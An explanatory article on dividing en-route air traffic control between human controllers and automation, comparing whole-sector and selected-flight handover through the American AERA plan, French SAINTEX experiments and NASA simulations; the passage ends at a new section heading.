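# Handing a whole sector or only selected flights to automation in air traffic control

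## How a sector is controlled, and two ways to share it with automation

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and keeps traffic moving. En-route control covers flights between the climb away from one airport and the approach to another. Computers already display the traffic, match flight plans to radar tracks and warn of problems ahead, while people decide what each aircraft should do. Proposals to automate those decisions date back to the early 1980s and take two main forms. In a whole-sector handover, the automation controls every flight in a sector, or block of airspace. In a selected-traffic handover, it controls some of the sector's flights and a human controller keeps the others.

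### How two people run a sector

A sector is a block of airspace with sides, a floor and a ceiling, and one controller or a pair of controllers is responsible for everything in it. Busy regions need many sectors, some stacked in layers. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft, is set at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Two people staff each sector there. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has final authority over the sector. The coordinating controller makes arrangements with neighbouring sectors to keep the executive's workload manageable.

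*Executive and Planner Controller*, an article in the online aviation-safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, gives an example of the pair at work, calling the coordinating controller the planner. The executive notices that the paths of two aircraft will diverge beyond a certain point, and that a direct route would let one of them reach its requested level sooner. The planner gets approval from the next sector. The executive waits until the aircraft to be rerouted has climbed above the other, then sends it along the direct route.

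Controllers give pilots instructions called clearances, which may assign a level, a heading, a speed or a direct route to a point ahead. When a flight is about to leave the sector, the controller transfers it and tells the pilots to change to the next sector's radio frequency. This happens many times on a long flight.

Neighbouring control units sign letters of agreement that fix the levels and places at which flights pass from one unit to the other, so controllers do not have to negotiate each transfer. Sectors inside the same unit use local instructions instead, according to SKYbrary's *ATC Team Coordination*. De Rooij points out that the letters reduce mental effort by cutting down the number of places where flights can get in each other's way at or just beyond a boundary. However, an aircraft that must cross at an agreed point and level may have to leave its best route or height to do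 so.

### Twenty minutes ahead, and two

En-route controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Either distance is enough, so one aircraft may cross directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A conflict is a predicted breach of this separation minimum, when both distances will be too small at the same time.

Two kinds of software detect such moments. Medium-term conflict detection compares predicted trajectories, based on flight plans, up to 20 minutes ahead. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in that time, which may take it all the way across a sector. According to SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025), the planning controller can ignore a warning if the conflict will probably dissolve, change the conditions on which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or leave the problem to the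 executive controller. The software can also mark pairs of aircraft that will stay safely apart but block each other's options, for instance when one occupies the other's preferred level.

Short-term conflict alert, or STCA, is simpler than medium-term detection and acts later, to catch conflicts that everybody missed. It projects each aircraft's path in a straight line from its present position, heading and speed, and sounds an alarm up to two minutes ahead if the result looks dangerous. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, classes STCA as a safety net in its guidelines, and centres are to ignore it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. Medium-term detection, by contrast, is a working tool and may change how controllers plan.

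### Clearances without a voice

Controllers still give many clearances by radio, one at a time, on a frequency shared by every aircraft in the sector. With controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), they can send the same clearances as digital messages. A clearance to climb, for example, appears on a cockpit display, and the pilot answers WILCO (will comply) or UNABLE.

De Rooij treats wide use of controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) as a prerequisite for automated controllers, and he expects future automation not to speak to pilots at all. With CPDLC, clearances don't depend on a human voice. The automation can also send a clearance to one aircraft while the human controller is talking to another, so neither has to wait for the radio frequency to be free.

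The link is slow. A voice reply usually comes within seconds, but SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* warns that a CPDLC reply can take several minutes, and international practice limits the link to messages that are not time-critical. The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* tells controllers not to use it for immediate clearances unless voice is not feasible. EUROCONTROL's *Recommended Practices for CPDLC in Europe* (2026) sets the ground system's timeout at 120 seconds, as long as the whole warning that STCA gives. An automated controller with only this link has to resolve conflicts early, in the medium-term window, so de Rooij expects flights that need quick tactical handling to stay with human controllers.

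Some aircraft also lack the link. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1770* (2023) requires it above 28,500 feet but exempts, among others, aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate before 1995 and a list of types that includes the Boeing 757 and the Airbus A340. Maastricht's airspace begins 4,000 feet below where the requirement starts. Equipage, the communication and navigation equipment an aircraft carries, will therefore differ between flights in the same sector for years to come.

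### Five flights, three arrangements

An example sector has five aircraft in it. A flies east, level at 35,000 feet. B flies north, level at 39,000 feet, with no other aircraft near it. C has just taken off from an airport below and is climbing from 25,000 to 37,000 feet. It will pass 2 miles from A and only 500 feet above it, which is a conflict. D is descending from 38,000 to 26,000 feet, well clear of the other four, and will leave across the southern boundary. E flies west, level at 32,000 feet, and has no datalink.

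| Flight | Whole sector | By stream (overflights) | Flight by flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, level, in conflict with C | automation | automation | human |
| B, level, alone | automation | automation | automation |
| C, climbing | automation | human | human |
| D, descending | automation | human | human |
| E, level, no datalink | automation, but out of its reach | human | human |

In a whole-sector handover, the automation controls both A and C. It can stop C's climb at 34,000 feet until the two have passed each other, without having to tell anyone else. E is a problem because the automation cannot contact it. The centre must either keep such aircraft out of the sector or have a person available to speak to them.

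A different kind of problem can arise at the southern boundary. Suppose a human controller runs the sector beyond it, and a sixth aircraft, F, is climbing there through 26,000 feet, about 15 miles past the boundary. D will meet F about two minutes after crossing. The automation controls D until the transfer and the human controls F throughout, so neither can resolve the conflict alone without moving its own aircraft based on a guess about the other. A letter of agreement can prevent the conflict, for example by holding departures at 25,000 feet until they are past the arrivals, but only if the automation follows the same letter as the controllers in the neighboring sector.

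Delegation by stream is a middle option between handing over a whole sector and handing over individual flights. The automation receives one kind of traffic, such as all overflights, which de Rooij considers less prone to conflict than climbing and descending aircraft that have to merge with others. A and B go to the automation, as would E if it had datalink, and the human keeps C and D. Two people now handle D's meeting with F, as they do today. The conflict between A and C becomes a mixed conflict, in which automation controls one flight and a human controls the other.

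In a mixed conflict, the human and the automation may each choose a reasonable solution that fails when combined with the other's. The human may stop C at 34,000 feet to pass beneath A while the automation brings A down 1,000 feet to pass beneath C. Either move alone would have solved the problem, but together they put both aircraft at 34,000 feet, so one side has to be responsible for the solution. De Rooij looks at a proposal from flight-centric control, in which each human controller follows particular flights instead of managing an area. An algorithm picks who must act so as to disturb the planned trajectories least. He doubts that this carries over to a human and a machine. Controllers may prefer to solve every mixed conflict themselves, since they have a plan that the automation probably has no record of. But they are also likely to know less about A, which they delegated, than about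 C, and may need extra time to work out what to do. A delegated flight can therefore still add to the controller's work, and a simple count of delegated flights overstates how much work delegation saves.

The allocation in the last column of the table avoids the mixed conflict by assigning each flight individually. A and C interact, so either the human or the automation should control both. Here the human takes them, which leaves the automation with only B, one flight in five. Giving both A and C to the automation would also have avoided a mixed conflict, provided that the automation can manage a climbing aircraft. If another overflight conflicted with A, it would have to be assigned together with A and C. In dense traffic, such chains could link most of the flights in a sector, and a flight-by-flight scheme would then tend to hand over either nearly all of them or very few.

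### One function for all flights, or all functions for some

A level of automation is a grade on a scale of how tasks are divided between machine and human. De Rooij distinguishes two strategies for raising it. Under a function-based strategy, all flights move up together, one function at a time. Software might first detect conflicts for all five aircraft, then propose solutions for all five, then also send the clearances that the controller has approved. Under a constraint-based strategy, a limited set of flights goes straight to a high level, and the set grows as the system matures. He compares the first strategy to adaptive cruise control, which takes over one part of the driving and leaves the driver to steer, and the second to a driverless taxi, which does all of the driving within a limited area. Whole-sector and selected-traffic handover are both constraint-based in this sense, with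 automation limited to a piece of airspace in the first and to certain flights in the second.

Function-based automation tends to produce serial work, in which a problem passes from the machine to the human and back. For example, if the software proposes stopping C at 34,000 feet, the controller checks A, C, other traffic near that level and C's exit conditions before accepting. Checking the proposal can take as long as solving the problem from scratch, or longer, and de Rooij likens the software to a trainee who needs an instructor in the next chair. Flight-based automation allows parallel work, in which the automation handles B from entry to exit while the controller handles A and C. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue for parallel work because it leaves controllers with the complete job on their own flights, whereas serial work gradually turns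 them into supervisors.

De Rooij accepts that automating one function at a time has advantages. Controllers can come to trust one function before the next arrives, and a centre can begin with easy tasks such as transferring a flight to the next sector. But he objects to the intermediate steps, where human and machine share authority over the same aircraft, especially once the software starts to choose and carry out solutions. Better detection and display raise fewer such difficulties.

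De Rooij calls one fully automated sector beside a fully manual one the most extreme form of parallel work, but says that even this only approximates the ideal, because flights in the two sectors affect each other, as D and F do. Human controllers of neighbouring sectors often sit side by side or have a direct telephone line, and they learn a good deal from each other's tone of voice and posture. An automated neighbour offers none of this unless its designers build a substitute. Responsibility is another, perhaps greater, difficulty. De Rooij leaves the human controller with final responsibility for every flight, including delegated ones. A controller who must answer for B has a reason to keep checking it, and the more checking the rules require, the more serial the work becomes.

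### What keeps a flight inside the scope

A system that may handle only some situations needs a definition of those situations that a computer can apply. In Europe's official scale of automation levels, the "predefined scope" is the set of situations that the automation may handle without a human. Designers can build this scope from scope conditions, which are requirements that software can test. Three simple conditions are enough to sort the five flights.

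A designer might require a flight to have a working CPDLC connection, which rules out E. The designer might also require it to leave the sector within 2,000 feet of its entry level, the threshold de Rooij uses in one of his schemes to distinguish overflights from other flights. C and D fail this test because each must climb or descend 12,000 feet. A third requirement might be that no other aircraft comes within, say, 10 miles of the flight unless it is at least 1,000 feet above or below. The 10-mile figure is larger than the separation minimum because predictions are uncertain, and medium-term detection systems may also use thresholds of their own. A fails this test because of C. B passes all three tests. Planners of ARGOS, Maastricht's automation project, call such a flight "basic", meaning that it should need little attention or intervention.

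A flight that passes at the boundary may still fail later in the crossing. The flight plan gives the level change in advance, but a pilot may ask for a different level on the way. A datalink connection can drop without notice, and if that happens before the pilots have made voice contact, the FAA's rules require the controller to establish voice contact. Spacing is the least stable of the three, because any new clearance can change it, including one the human gives to an aircraft of their own. If the controller turns C away from A and lets it climb on to 39,000 feet, C may come within 10 miles of B. B then falls outside the scope, and the automation hands it back to the controller, who is still busy with A and C. This transfer of a flight or a whole sector from the automation back to the human is called a return of control.

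## Early designs: the American AERA plan and the French conflict-sharing experiments

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to let computers control nearly all en-route traffic. The MITRE Corporation developed the concept, called automated en-route air traffic control (AERA), which is an early design for whole-sector handover. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Valenciennes in northern France tried a more limited approach in a simulated sector, where a program resolved certain conflicts and a controller handled everything else. This counts as selected-traffic handover, although the team handed over conflicts rather than individual flights.

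### What AERA would have taken over

*Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1982) described the plan to the US Congress. Computers would work out a clearance for every aircraft under control, giving it a fuel-efficient, conflict-free path. They would then compose messages to the aircraft, send them by datalink or radio, compare each aircraft's progress with its planned path, and revise that path if the two diverged. Because the computers would plan across several sectors and further ahead than controllers do, most conflicts would never arise. In the example sector, C's clearance would have included from the start a stop below A or a path around it. A tactical function would catch the remaining conflicts before collision-avoidance equipment had to act.

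Controllers would manage by exception. They would oversee the equipment, handle emergencies, and intervene only in situations or places where the computers could not reliably resolve a conflict. They would no longer have to picture the overall pattern of traffic.

The FAA planned to automate in stages, starting with the most routine tasks. In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, a memoir of his years as an engineer at MITRE, Nelson (2024) recalls a basic version followed by three numbered phases, which would gradually move decisions from controllers to computers. The FAA's 1985 schedule, which he quotes, called for new computers in late 1992, AERA 1 in 1993, and then AERA 2 and then AERA 3 by 2000. AERA 3 would have replaced human sector controllers with automation, which people would have supervised much as operators supervise a power network. In de Rooij's terms, this was a function-based strategy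 with whole-sector handover as its last step.

Nelson worked on AERA 3 with a team of controllers. He thinks that he and his colleagues had some success in persuading the controllers that leaving minute-by-minute control to the machine was an advantage.

### Twice as many aircraft, and a computer failure

The FAA expected large savings. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, preliminary estimates suggested that each controller could handle perhaps twice as many aircraft as before. One estimate multiplied the en-route centres' 1979 cost of $375 million by 1.6 for traffic growth and counted half of the result, $300 million, as the annual saving. More direct routes would save domestic airlines about 3 percent of their fuel. Safety was another argument for automation. Controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting, inattention and poor coordination, accounted for about 60 percent of the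 cases in which aircraft came closer than the separation minimum, and computers are well suited to repetitive work that demands constant attention.

In *Back To The Future*, an article for the international federation of controllers' associations, Domogala describes AERA 3 as a way to replace a disruptive workforce. He dates it to the aftermath of the 1981 strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. MITRE had already issued a report on AERA's operational concept in May 1979, so the strike was not the origin of the idea, though it may have made automation more attractive.

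The doubling of traffic per controller looks less attractive when computer failures are considered. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that without an adequate automated backup, people would have difficulty running the system by hand if AERA failed. In 1982, when the main computer failed, controllers turned their screens horizontal and laid plastic markers on them to identify the aircraft, because the backup radar display could not show call signs or intended routes. This manual method is much easier for someone who already knows which aircraft is which and where each is going. An AERA controller would not have needed to know this before the failure, and would have had a larger airspace and perhaps twice as many aircraft to identify.

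The Office of Technology Assessment suggested two kinds of remedy. Computers at different centres could be built from similar modules and back each other up, so that controllers would have to take over less often. The design would also have to hold the controller's attention and supply enough information to deal promptly with anything unusual. This second remedy seems hard to reconcile with management by exception, which gives the controller little reason to follow ordinary traffic.

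AERA 3 also relied on equipment in the aircraft. Nelson recalls that the development of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it, strongly influenced the concept, because planners supposed that suitably equipped aircraft could keep themselves safe at short range. Domogala objects that TCAS is not nearly reliable enough to be responsible for separation. He adds that satellite navigation can also fail, so a centre needs people for such emergencies, and they have to keep up their skills. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) likewise observed that when equipment fails, safety depends entirely on the skills of controllers and pilots.

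The argument was never settled in operation. In 1994 Congress cancelled the Advanced Automation System, the computers on which AERA was to run, apparently because of money, and this ended further demonstration of AERA 3. The FAA had promised lower costs to the taxpayer, but Nelson and his colleagues found no saving in the agency's own budget, although they expected the benefits to airspace users to outweigh the cost of the whole programme. By then the estimated cost had risen to around $3 billion. Nelson took part in that analysis and regrets the decision, so his account is not neutral. He knew of only one AERA function in service by 2011, a version of the flight plan probe, which looks ahead along a proposed route. De Rooij cites a 1987 article by Hunt and Zellweger as an example of the long-lived expectation that highly automated control would soon be operational, and notes that people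 still do most of the work. Because money was the apparent reason for AERA's cancellation, it is poor evidence against handing over whole sectors, but it does show that a function-based plan can run for a long time before reaching the step meant to justify it.

### A solver that took only simple conflicts

When traffic saturates a sector, a control centre can split it in two, but smaller sectors require more coordination between neighbours and leave less room to resolve conflicts. Because this limits how far extra staff can help, French researchers tried giving some of the work to a program called SAINTEX (a French acronym for an experimental automatic system for night traffic control). Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996) report two experiments with it in *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*.

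SAINTEX projected the paths of aircraft in and near the sector, looked for conflicts, and sorted them into those it could solve and those it could not. The first version accepted only conflicts between two aircraft that were in level flight, would stay at their levels, and would cross the sector in a straight line from an entry point to an exit point. SAINTEX then calculated a turn for one aircraft, sent the instruction at the right time, and returned the aircraft to its original heading once the conflict had passed. These limits were in effect scope conditions, because the software tested every conflict against them before anyone could hand it over.

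In the example sector, SAINTEX would have had nothing to do. B has no conflict, and SAINTEX could not have taken the one between A and C because C is climbing. If B had been flying at A's level and on course to cross its path, SAINTEX could have taken that conflict. SAINTEX is almost the reverse of a scheme that delegates basic flights. Handing over a whole conflict keeps it from becoming a mixed one, but an aircraft that SAINTEX had turned could still get in the way of one the controller was handling.

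### Allocation by the controller or by an algorithm

The first experiment compared two ways of deciding who should solve a conflict. In the explicit mode, the controller decided. Every aircraft began under human control, and the screen showed conflicts that SAINTEX could solve in a special colour, with its proposed turn and the latest time at which it could act. An overloaded controller could transfer a conflict to SAINTEX and change the allocation afterwards.

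In the implicit mode, an algorithm estimated the demands of the controller's tasks in real time. When they exceeded a set maximum, it transferred the solvable conflict with the nearest deadline to SAINTEX. The controller could not overrule the algorithm.

Nine qualified controllers, all men, took part. After a two-hour training session in the explicit mode, each worked under three conditions (without help, in the explicit mode and in the implicit mode), with a different traffic scenario each time. To overload the controllers, the researchers used a large imaginary sector with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts.

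Eight of the nine rated the run without help as the most demanding on TLX, a standard self-rating of workload. They were split on the two modes, with four rating their workload lower when the algorithm allocated conflicts and four when they did so themselves. Fuel use and safety were also worse without help. Lemoine and colleagues measured safety as the number of air-misses (aircraft passing too close together) per conflict. The implicit mode appeared safest, and safety improved as SAINTEX took a larger share of the conflicts.

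With nine people and one run per mode, the evidence that the implicit mode outperformed the explicit one is much weaker than the evidence that help made a difference. Because the traffic was meant to overload the controllers, the results also provide little evidence about quieter periods.

The controllers disliked the implicit mode, even though it performed best, because they could not take a conflict back when SAINTEX's solution was not the best one. In the explicit mode, the executive controller, whom the French call the radar controller, had to resolve conflicts and also do part of the planner's job, predicting conflicts and deciding who should deal with them. Decades later, De Rooij's first Delft experiment also let the controller choose what to hand to automation, but the choice was between whole flights rather than individual conflicts.

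Both modes had a weakness in timing. A controller with little to do might solve an easy conflict that SAINTEX could have taken, then become overloaded a few minutes later when a difficult one appears that only a human can handle. By then it is too late to pass the easy conflict to SAINTEX. An allocation rule that considers only the present workload tends to make this mistake, so the researchers looked for one that planned ahead.

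### Giving the decision to the planner

The second experiment added a workstation for the planning controller, known in France as the organic controller, and a scheduling program called PLAF. The program treated the executive's work as a list of tasks, each with an earliest start, a deadline, a duration and a label for whether SAINTEX could do it. It searched for groups of tasks that one person could not finish without overlap. For example, the executive could not handle two conflicts that each needed three minutes of attention within the same four minutes, so PLAF would assign one to SAINTEX if it was simple enough. If both involved climbing aircraft, SAINTEX could take neither, and the executive would remain overloaded.

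Three pairs of qualified controllers worked with the system over three weeks at France's East En-Route Control Centre. The researchers built the scenarios from real traffic, with about 60 aircraft an hour in an area that combined nine existing sectors. Each pair worked in three conditions, in an order that varied between pairs: without help, with the planner allocating conflicts, and with PLAF allocating them while the planner could return any of them to the executive. The published findings come from questionnaires about the six controllers' opinions of the arrangement and don't measure how well it worked.

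All the executives preferred the planner to allocate the conflicts, since the planner has more information, gets it earlier, and perhaps has more time. Planners gave a conflict to SAINTEX when the executive was overloaded and SAINTEX's solution worked without creating a new conflict. The executives said this reduced their workload and let them concentrate on harder problems, though they thought SAINTEX's solutions wasted fuel and flying time.

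The executive controllers delegated a third of the sector's traffic to SAINTEX but kept checking what it did, which they likened to how they already checked other automatic systems at work. Such checking brings back some of the serial work that delegation is meant to avoid. The simulation also had no radio or telephone conversations, which controllers normally overhear and remember. They had to search the electronic flight strips for the same information instead, which could take longer. A controller who had to take back a flight would have had less information to work from.

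When Lemoine and colleagues asked about using SAINTEX in the real control room, the controllers called it useless and inapplicable. Traffic at the time was so light that giving work away would have left them with too little to do. The program also ignored weather, military zones, aircraft breakdowns and the behaviour of pilots. It needed straight routes to solve its share of the conflicts, but these made it harder for the controllers to find their own. Straight routes suit quiet night traffic, but by day aircraft follow a series of beacons, partly because this makes conflicts easier to detect. Controllers found conflicts by noticing on their paper strips that two flights would pass over the same beacon at the same time. In the experiment each route had no more than two beacons, so that method no longer worked.

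## NASA's simulations: automation for all aircraft, or only for the equipped

By 2009, fifteen years after AERA lost the computers it was to run on, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California were testing a similar division of work with controllers in a simulator. In their main design, the automation handled every aircraft in the sector. In one experiment, it handled only the aircraft with datalink, and a controller handled the others by voice. As in the 1980s, the aim was to let one person look after far more traffic.

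### From a predicted path to a clearance

The design came from NASA researcher Heinz Erzberger's Advanced Airspace Concept. Computers on the ground predict each aircraft's position and altitude throughout its flight. To keep the predictions accurate, each aircraft broadcasts its position and speed, and an onboard flight management system steers it along the planned path. The computers compare all the paths to look for conflicts. They also transfer aircraft between sectors and send pilots their next radio frequency by datalink.

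*Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes the two programs that resolve conflicts. The Auto-Resolver handles conflicts that are more than three minutes away from a loss of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. It works out a complete new path that leads the aircraft back to its original route. With less than three minutes left, a simpler program called TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment) picks a new heading for one or both aircraft. The turn should keep them apart for a few minutes, but it leaves them without a planned route.

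The Auto-Resolver could send a solution straight to the aircraft only if the solution stayed within preset limits. Otherwise the controller had to handle the conflict. The researchers adjusted these limits, which are scope conditions, between two simulations. *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment* (Homola, Martin and colleagues, 2011) describes the 2010 simulation, and *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team in Simulated NextGen* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2012 one.

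| | 2010 simulation | 2012 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Resolver may act | 10 to 3 minutes before loss of separation | 8 to 3 minutes before |
| Largest turn | 60 degrees | 60 degrees |
| Largest level change | 2,200 feet | 2,200 feet |
| Largest speed change | 50 knots | 50 knots |
| Longest delay | no figure given | 90 seconds |
| TSAFE sends its turn | 2 minutes before | 2 minutes before |
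| Return to route after a TSAFE turn | controller | automation |
| Controller can block automatic clearances | no | yes |

One version of the paper by Cabrall and colleagues gives the 2012 speed limit as 200 knots, but another version gives 50 knots, as do Mercer and colleagues.

Under the 2012 rules, the computers detect the conflict between A and the climbing C in the example sector nine minutes ahead. It appears in a list on the controller's screen with an empty box beside it, because the automation may not act yet. At eight minutes the box turns white and the Auto-Resolver starts looking for a solution. If it finds that A could descend from 35,000 to 33,000 feet until C has passed, that solution is within every limit, because the level change is 2,000 feet, A does not have to turn, and it loses very little time. The box turns green, then cyan once the automation has sent the clearance,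 without any action by the controller.

Now suppose that another aircraft is at 33,000 feet and the best remaining solution is to turn A by 70 degrees. The box turns yellow, and the controller has several minutes to resolve the conflict. The controller can ask the Auto-Resolver for a different solution, draw a new path on the screen while the software checks it for conflicts, or speak to the pilots.

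SAINTEX, the French program, filtered conflicts by what the aircraft were doing and excluded any that involved a climb. The NASA limits apply to the solution instead, so the automation can take on nearly any conflict and hand back only those that need a drastic remedy. This scope is much wider, but it depends on accurate path predictions. If C climbs more slowly than predicted, the conflict may appear only two and a half minutes ahead. TSAFE then displays a heading for A, C or both, and sends it when two minutes remain.

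The limits on the Auto-Resolver did not apply to TSAFE. In 2010, 19 percent of TSAFE's turns were 60 degrees or more. The automation therefore needed a controller's approval to turn an aircraft by 70 degrees when a conflict was six minutes away, but not when it was two minutes away. A late conflict leaves no time to ask, but this exemption gave the automation the most freedom when its predictions had just failed.

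### Three-hour runs at two to three times the traffic

In *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, Prevot, Homola and colleagues (2011) studied what routine work in such a sector would be like. On four afternoons in early 2010, twelve controllers took turns at eight simulated sectors above 29,000 feet in the central United States. Each sector had one controller, who worked for an hour, briefed a successor and took a half-hour break. Each three-hour run contained either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, all with datalink. One sector held 62 aircraft at its busiest, compared with a normal limit of 18 for these sectors.

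Sixty full labels would have covered the screen, so most aircraft appeared as an arrowhead with an altitude beside it. A full label opened when a conflict became urgent or when the controller asked for one. Controllers said that without the automation it would have been "almost impossible" to see whether two aircraft were about to conflict.

Controllers still steered aircraft around thunderstorms, adjusted their arrival times at busy airports, resolved the conflicts marked in yellow and returned aircraft to their routes after TSAFE had turned them. Homola and colleagues counted 7,296 clearances, of which controllers sent 69 percent, or about one a minute in each sector. Only 8 percent of the controllers' clearances were purely for conflicts. The automation had thus taken over most of the work of keeping aircraft apart throughout the sector, but a much smaller share of the controller's job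 as a whole.

Controllers' workload varied more with the tasks left to them than with the number of aircraft. Two runs had nearly the same traffic in the first hour, but controllers reported much more work in the one that began with storms. After periods of clear weather with few arrivals to schedule, they called the work dull and said they never had to step in.

The researchers had written 1,450 losses of separation into the scenarios, and 42 occurred. A loss counted only if two aircraft were within 5 miles and 800 feet of each other for at least 12 seconds. Over the 96 hours of sector time, this comes to one loss every 2.3 hours, which would be unacceptable in a real control room, even with such heavy traffic.

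Nearly all the problems began with prediction errors. The computers detected 2,819 conflicts, 87 percent of them with at least three minutes left, and Homola and colleagues found that none of these early detections led directly to a loss of separation. In all 42 losses, the computers had detected the conflict with less than three minutes left or not at all. Climbing and descending aircraft were involved in 25 percent of the conflicts detected early, 63 percent of those detected late and 69 percent of the losses. An aircraft's climb rate depends on its weight, its speed and the wind, and the ground computers have only rough values for all three.

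TSAFE, which should have caught the late conflicts, had a part in 22 of the 42 losses, either because its turn came too late or because the turn itself brought two aircraft together. Once an aircraft had left its planned path, the computers could only project it straight ahead for five minutes, so in dense traffic one turn could easily lead to another conflict. Controllers complained that TSAFE would turn a level aircraft even after they had solved the problem by stopping the other aircraft's descent. Prevot and colleagues attribute 12 percent of the losses, about five, to overlapping solutions by the controller and the automation. This is the same danger as when A descends and C stops its climb, leaving both at 34,000 feet. It can arise even between two automated flights if a controller steps in while the software is still resolving the conflict.

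Time on duty may also have mattered. Twenty losses occurred in the third hour of a run, compared with ten in the first. About 31 percent occurred in the first ten minutes or last three minutes of a controller's hour-long shift, though those periods make up only 22 percent of it. With 42 events, that difference could be chance, but handovers may have contributed, because the incoming controller has to learn the situation of 40 aircraft in a short briefing.

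The controllers rated their role at 4.33 out of 5 for acceptability, but on a different scale, about a quarter of the ratings after the third hour put the operation in the "uncontrollable" range. When controllers had time to spare and wanted more to do, they most often asked to approve climbs and descents themselves (13 of 17 answers). That would leave the automation with mostly level traffic, much like the "basic" flights that Maastricht's planners later chose for ARGOS.

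### One kind of automation, five ways to use it

For the 2012 simulation, the researchers acted on several complaints. The automation now put aircraft back on their routes after a TSAFE turn. Controllers could also type NU, for "no uplinks", to stop the automation from sending conflict resolutions to a particular aircraft. The block lasted until the controller lifted it or the aircraft entered the next sector.

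Five FAA supervisors still qualified as radar controllers each took one sector of Cleveland's airspace above 33,000 feet, with retired controllers on call to assist. They worked six 40-minute runs in this fully automated stage. Average traffic settled at 23 to 29 aircraft per sector, about twice the usual number. Cabrall and colleagues recorded only two losses of separation and attributed both to the simulation. In one, a person playing a pilot did not follow a clearance. In the other, an error in the scenario had placed two departing aircraft almost on top of each other.

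At the 2010 rate, the same 20 hours of sector time would have produced about nine losses, so the improvement looks real. It is less clear how much of it came from better automation, because the peaks were lower than in 2010, the runs were much shorter, and the controllers' duties, as Cabrall and colleagues list them, no longer included handling storms or arrival times.

The five controllers divided the work with the automation very differently. Of the 558 clearances that went to aircraft in conflict, the automation sent 288 without human involvement. Controllers blocked it 100 times, for about two minutes on average. The controller of sector 38 blocked it most often and also sent the largest share of clearances before the automation had started on a problem. This controller reported the highest workload of the five, though it was still low on the scale, and did not always trust the computer's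 solutions. In one answer, the controller described noticing a conflict before the computer did, blocking the automation, and then "separated them my way".

In sector 49 the automation sent the largest share of clearances by itself. The controller there never rated the workload above 2 out of 6 and gave time pressure the lowest possible score after every run. The controller of sector 59 also left a lot to the automation, but thought that "the hardest part will be to keep the controllers engaged".

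Temperament may explain some of this, but each controller stayed in one sector, and the sectors differed. Aircraft took longer to cross sector 49, and few of them were climbing or descending. Sector 38 was narrow. Two of the five controllers also raised a practical objection about climbing aircraft that had little to do with trust. TSAFE could only turn aircraft, so controllers who preferred to stop a climb had to act before it did. In the conflict between A and C, for example, a controller could simply stop C's climb at 34,000 feet.

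The NU command turned the fixed limits into an upper bound on what the automation could do, and how much it actually did depended on the controller. A centre that based its staffing on how the controller in sector 49 worked would have too few people on a day when everyone worked like the controller in sector 38.

### The controller keeps the aircraft without datalink

Every aircraft had datalink in the 2010 simulation and in the fully automated stage of 2012. *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace* (Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues, 2009) tested handing only selected flights to automation. All aircraft carried the same navigation equipment and broadcast their positions in the same way, differing only in whether they had datalink. The automation resolved conflicts between two aircraft with datalink, and the controller resolved all the others.

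When an equipped aircraft was in conflict with an unequipped one, the controller always had to resolve it. The controller could move either aircraft, but the researchers asked for the unequipped one to be moved whenever possible, to reward airlines that had paid for the equipment.

Two controllers and two supervisors took part, each running one sector alone for 45 minutes at a time. About 90 percent of flights were level in a Kansas City sector and about 80 percent in an Indianapolis sector. The number of equipped aircraft stayed near 0, 15, 30 or 45 during each run, while the number of unequipped aircraft rose from about 5 to 20. One controller could handle roughly 15 aircraft at the time. If the load became too great, a colleague acting as supervisor turned away further unequipped aircraft. Afterwards the participants and the acting supervisors estimated how many unequipped aircraft a controller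 could safely manage.

| Equipped aircraft | Unequipped aircraft judged manageable (Kansas City / Indianapolis) | Average mixed conflicts | Average losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 15 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 14 | 0.75 / 0 |
| 30 | 13 / 11 | 22 / 26 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| 45 | 10 / 9 | 31 / 45 | 1 / 2 |

By these estimates, which are the opinions of only four participants, with 45 automated aircraft in the sector the controller could handle seven or eight fewer by voice, but the total rose from 17 to about 55. The losses of separation, counted only when at least one aircraft was unequipped, occurred in runs that pushed the controller towards 20 unequipped aircraft. That is well beyond the numbers judged manageable with heavy automated traffic, so the losses do not show whether ten would have been safe.

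The equipped aircraft added to the work mainly through mixed conflicts. In the Indianapolis sector, the average number of conflicts between two unequipped aircraft stayed at 7 in every condition, while mixed conflicts rose to 45. The extra aircraft also filled levels that controllers might otherwise have used to resolve conflicts. Controllers preferred to change an aircraft's level, but in the same sector the share of conflicts they resolved with a turn rose from 7 to 27 percent as free levels ran out. They also had less time to look for their own solutions and relied more on those the software offered.

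In the discussion after the runs, the participants said they could manage only three unequipped aircraft that were climbing, descending or off their planned paths. The software detected conflicts for unequipped aircraft too, but reliably only while it had their correct paths. A controller who turned such an aircraft by voice had to give one instruction to leave the route and another to return, and the software could not reliably predict the aircraft's path until the second. Kopardekar and colleagues suggest that a controller might handle twelve unequipped aircraft among 45 equipped ones if all twelve keep to their paths, but that the sector could become uncontrollable if just three of them do not.

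### Whether to reserve airspace

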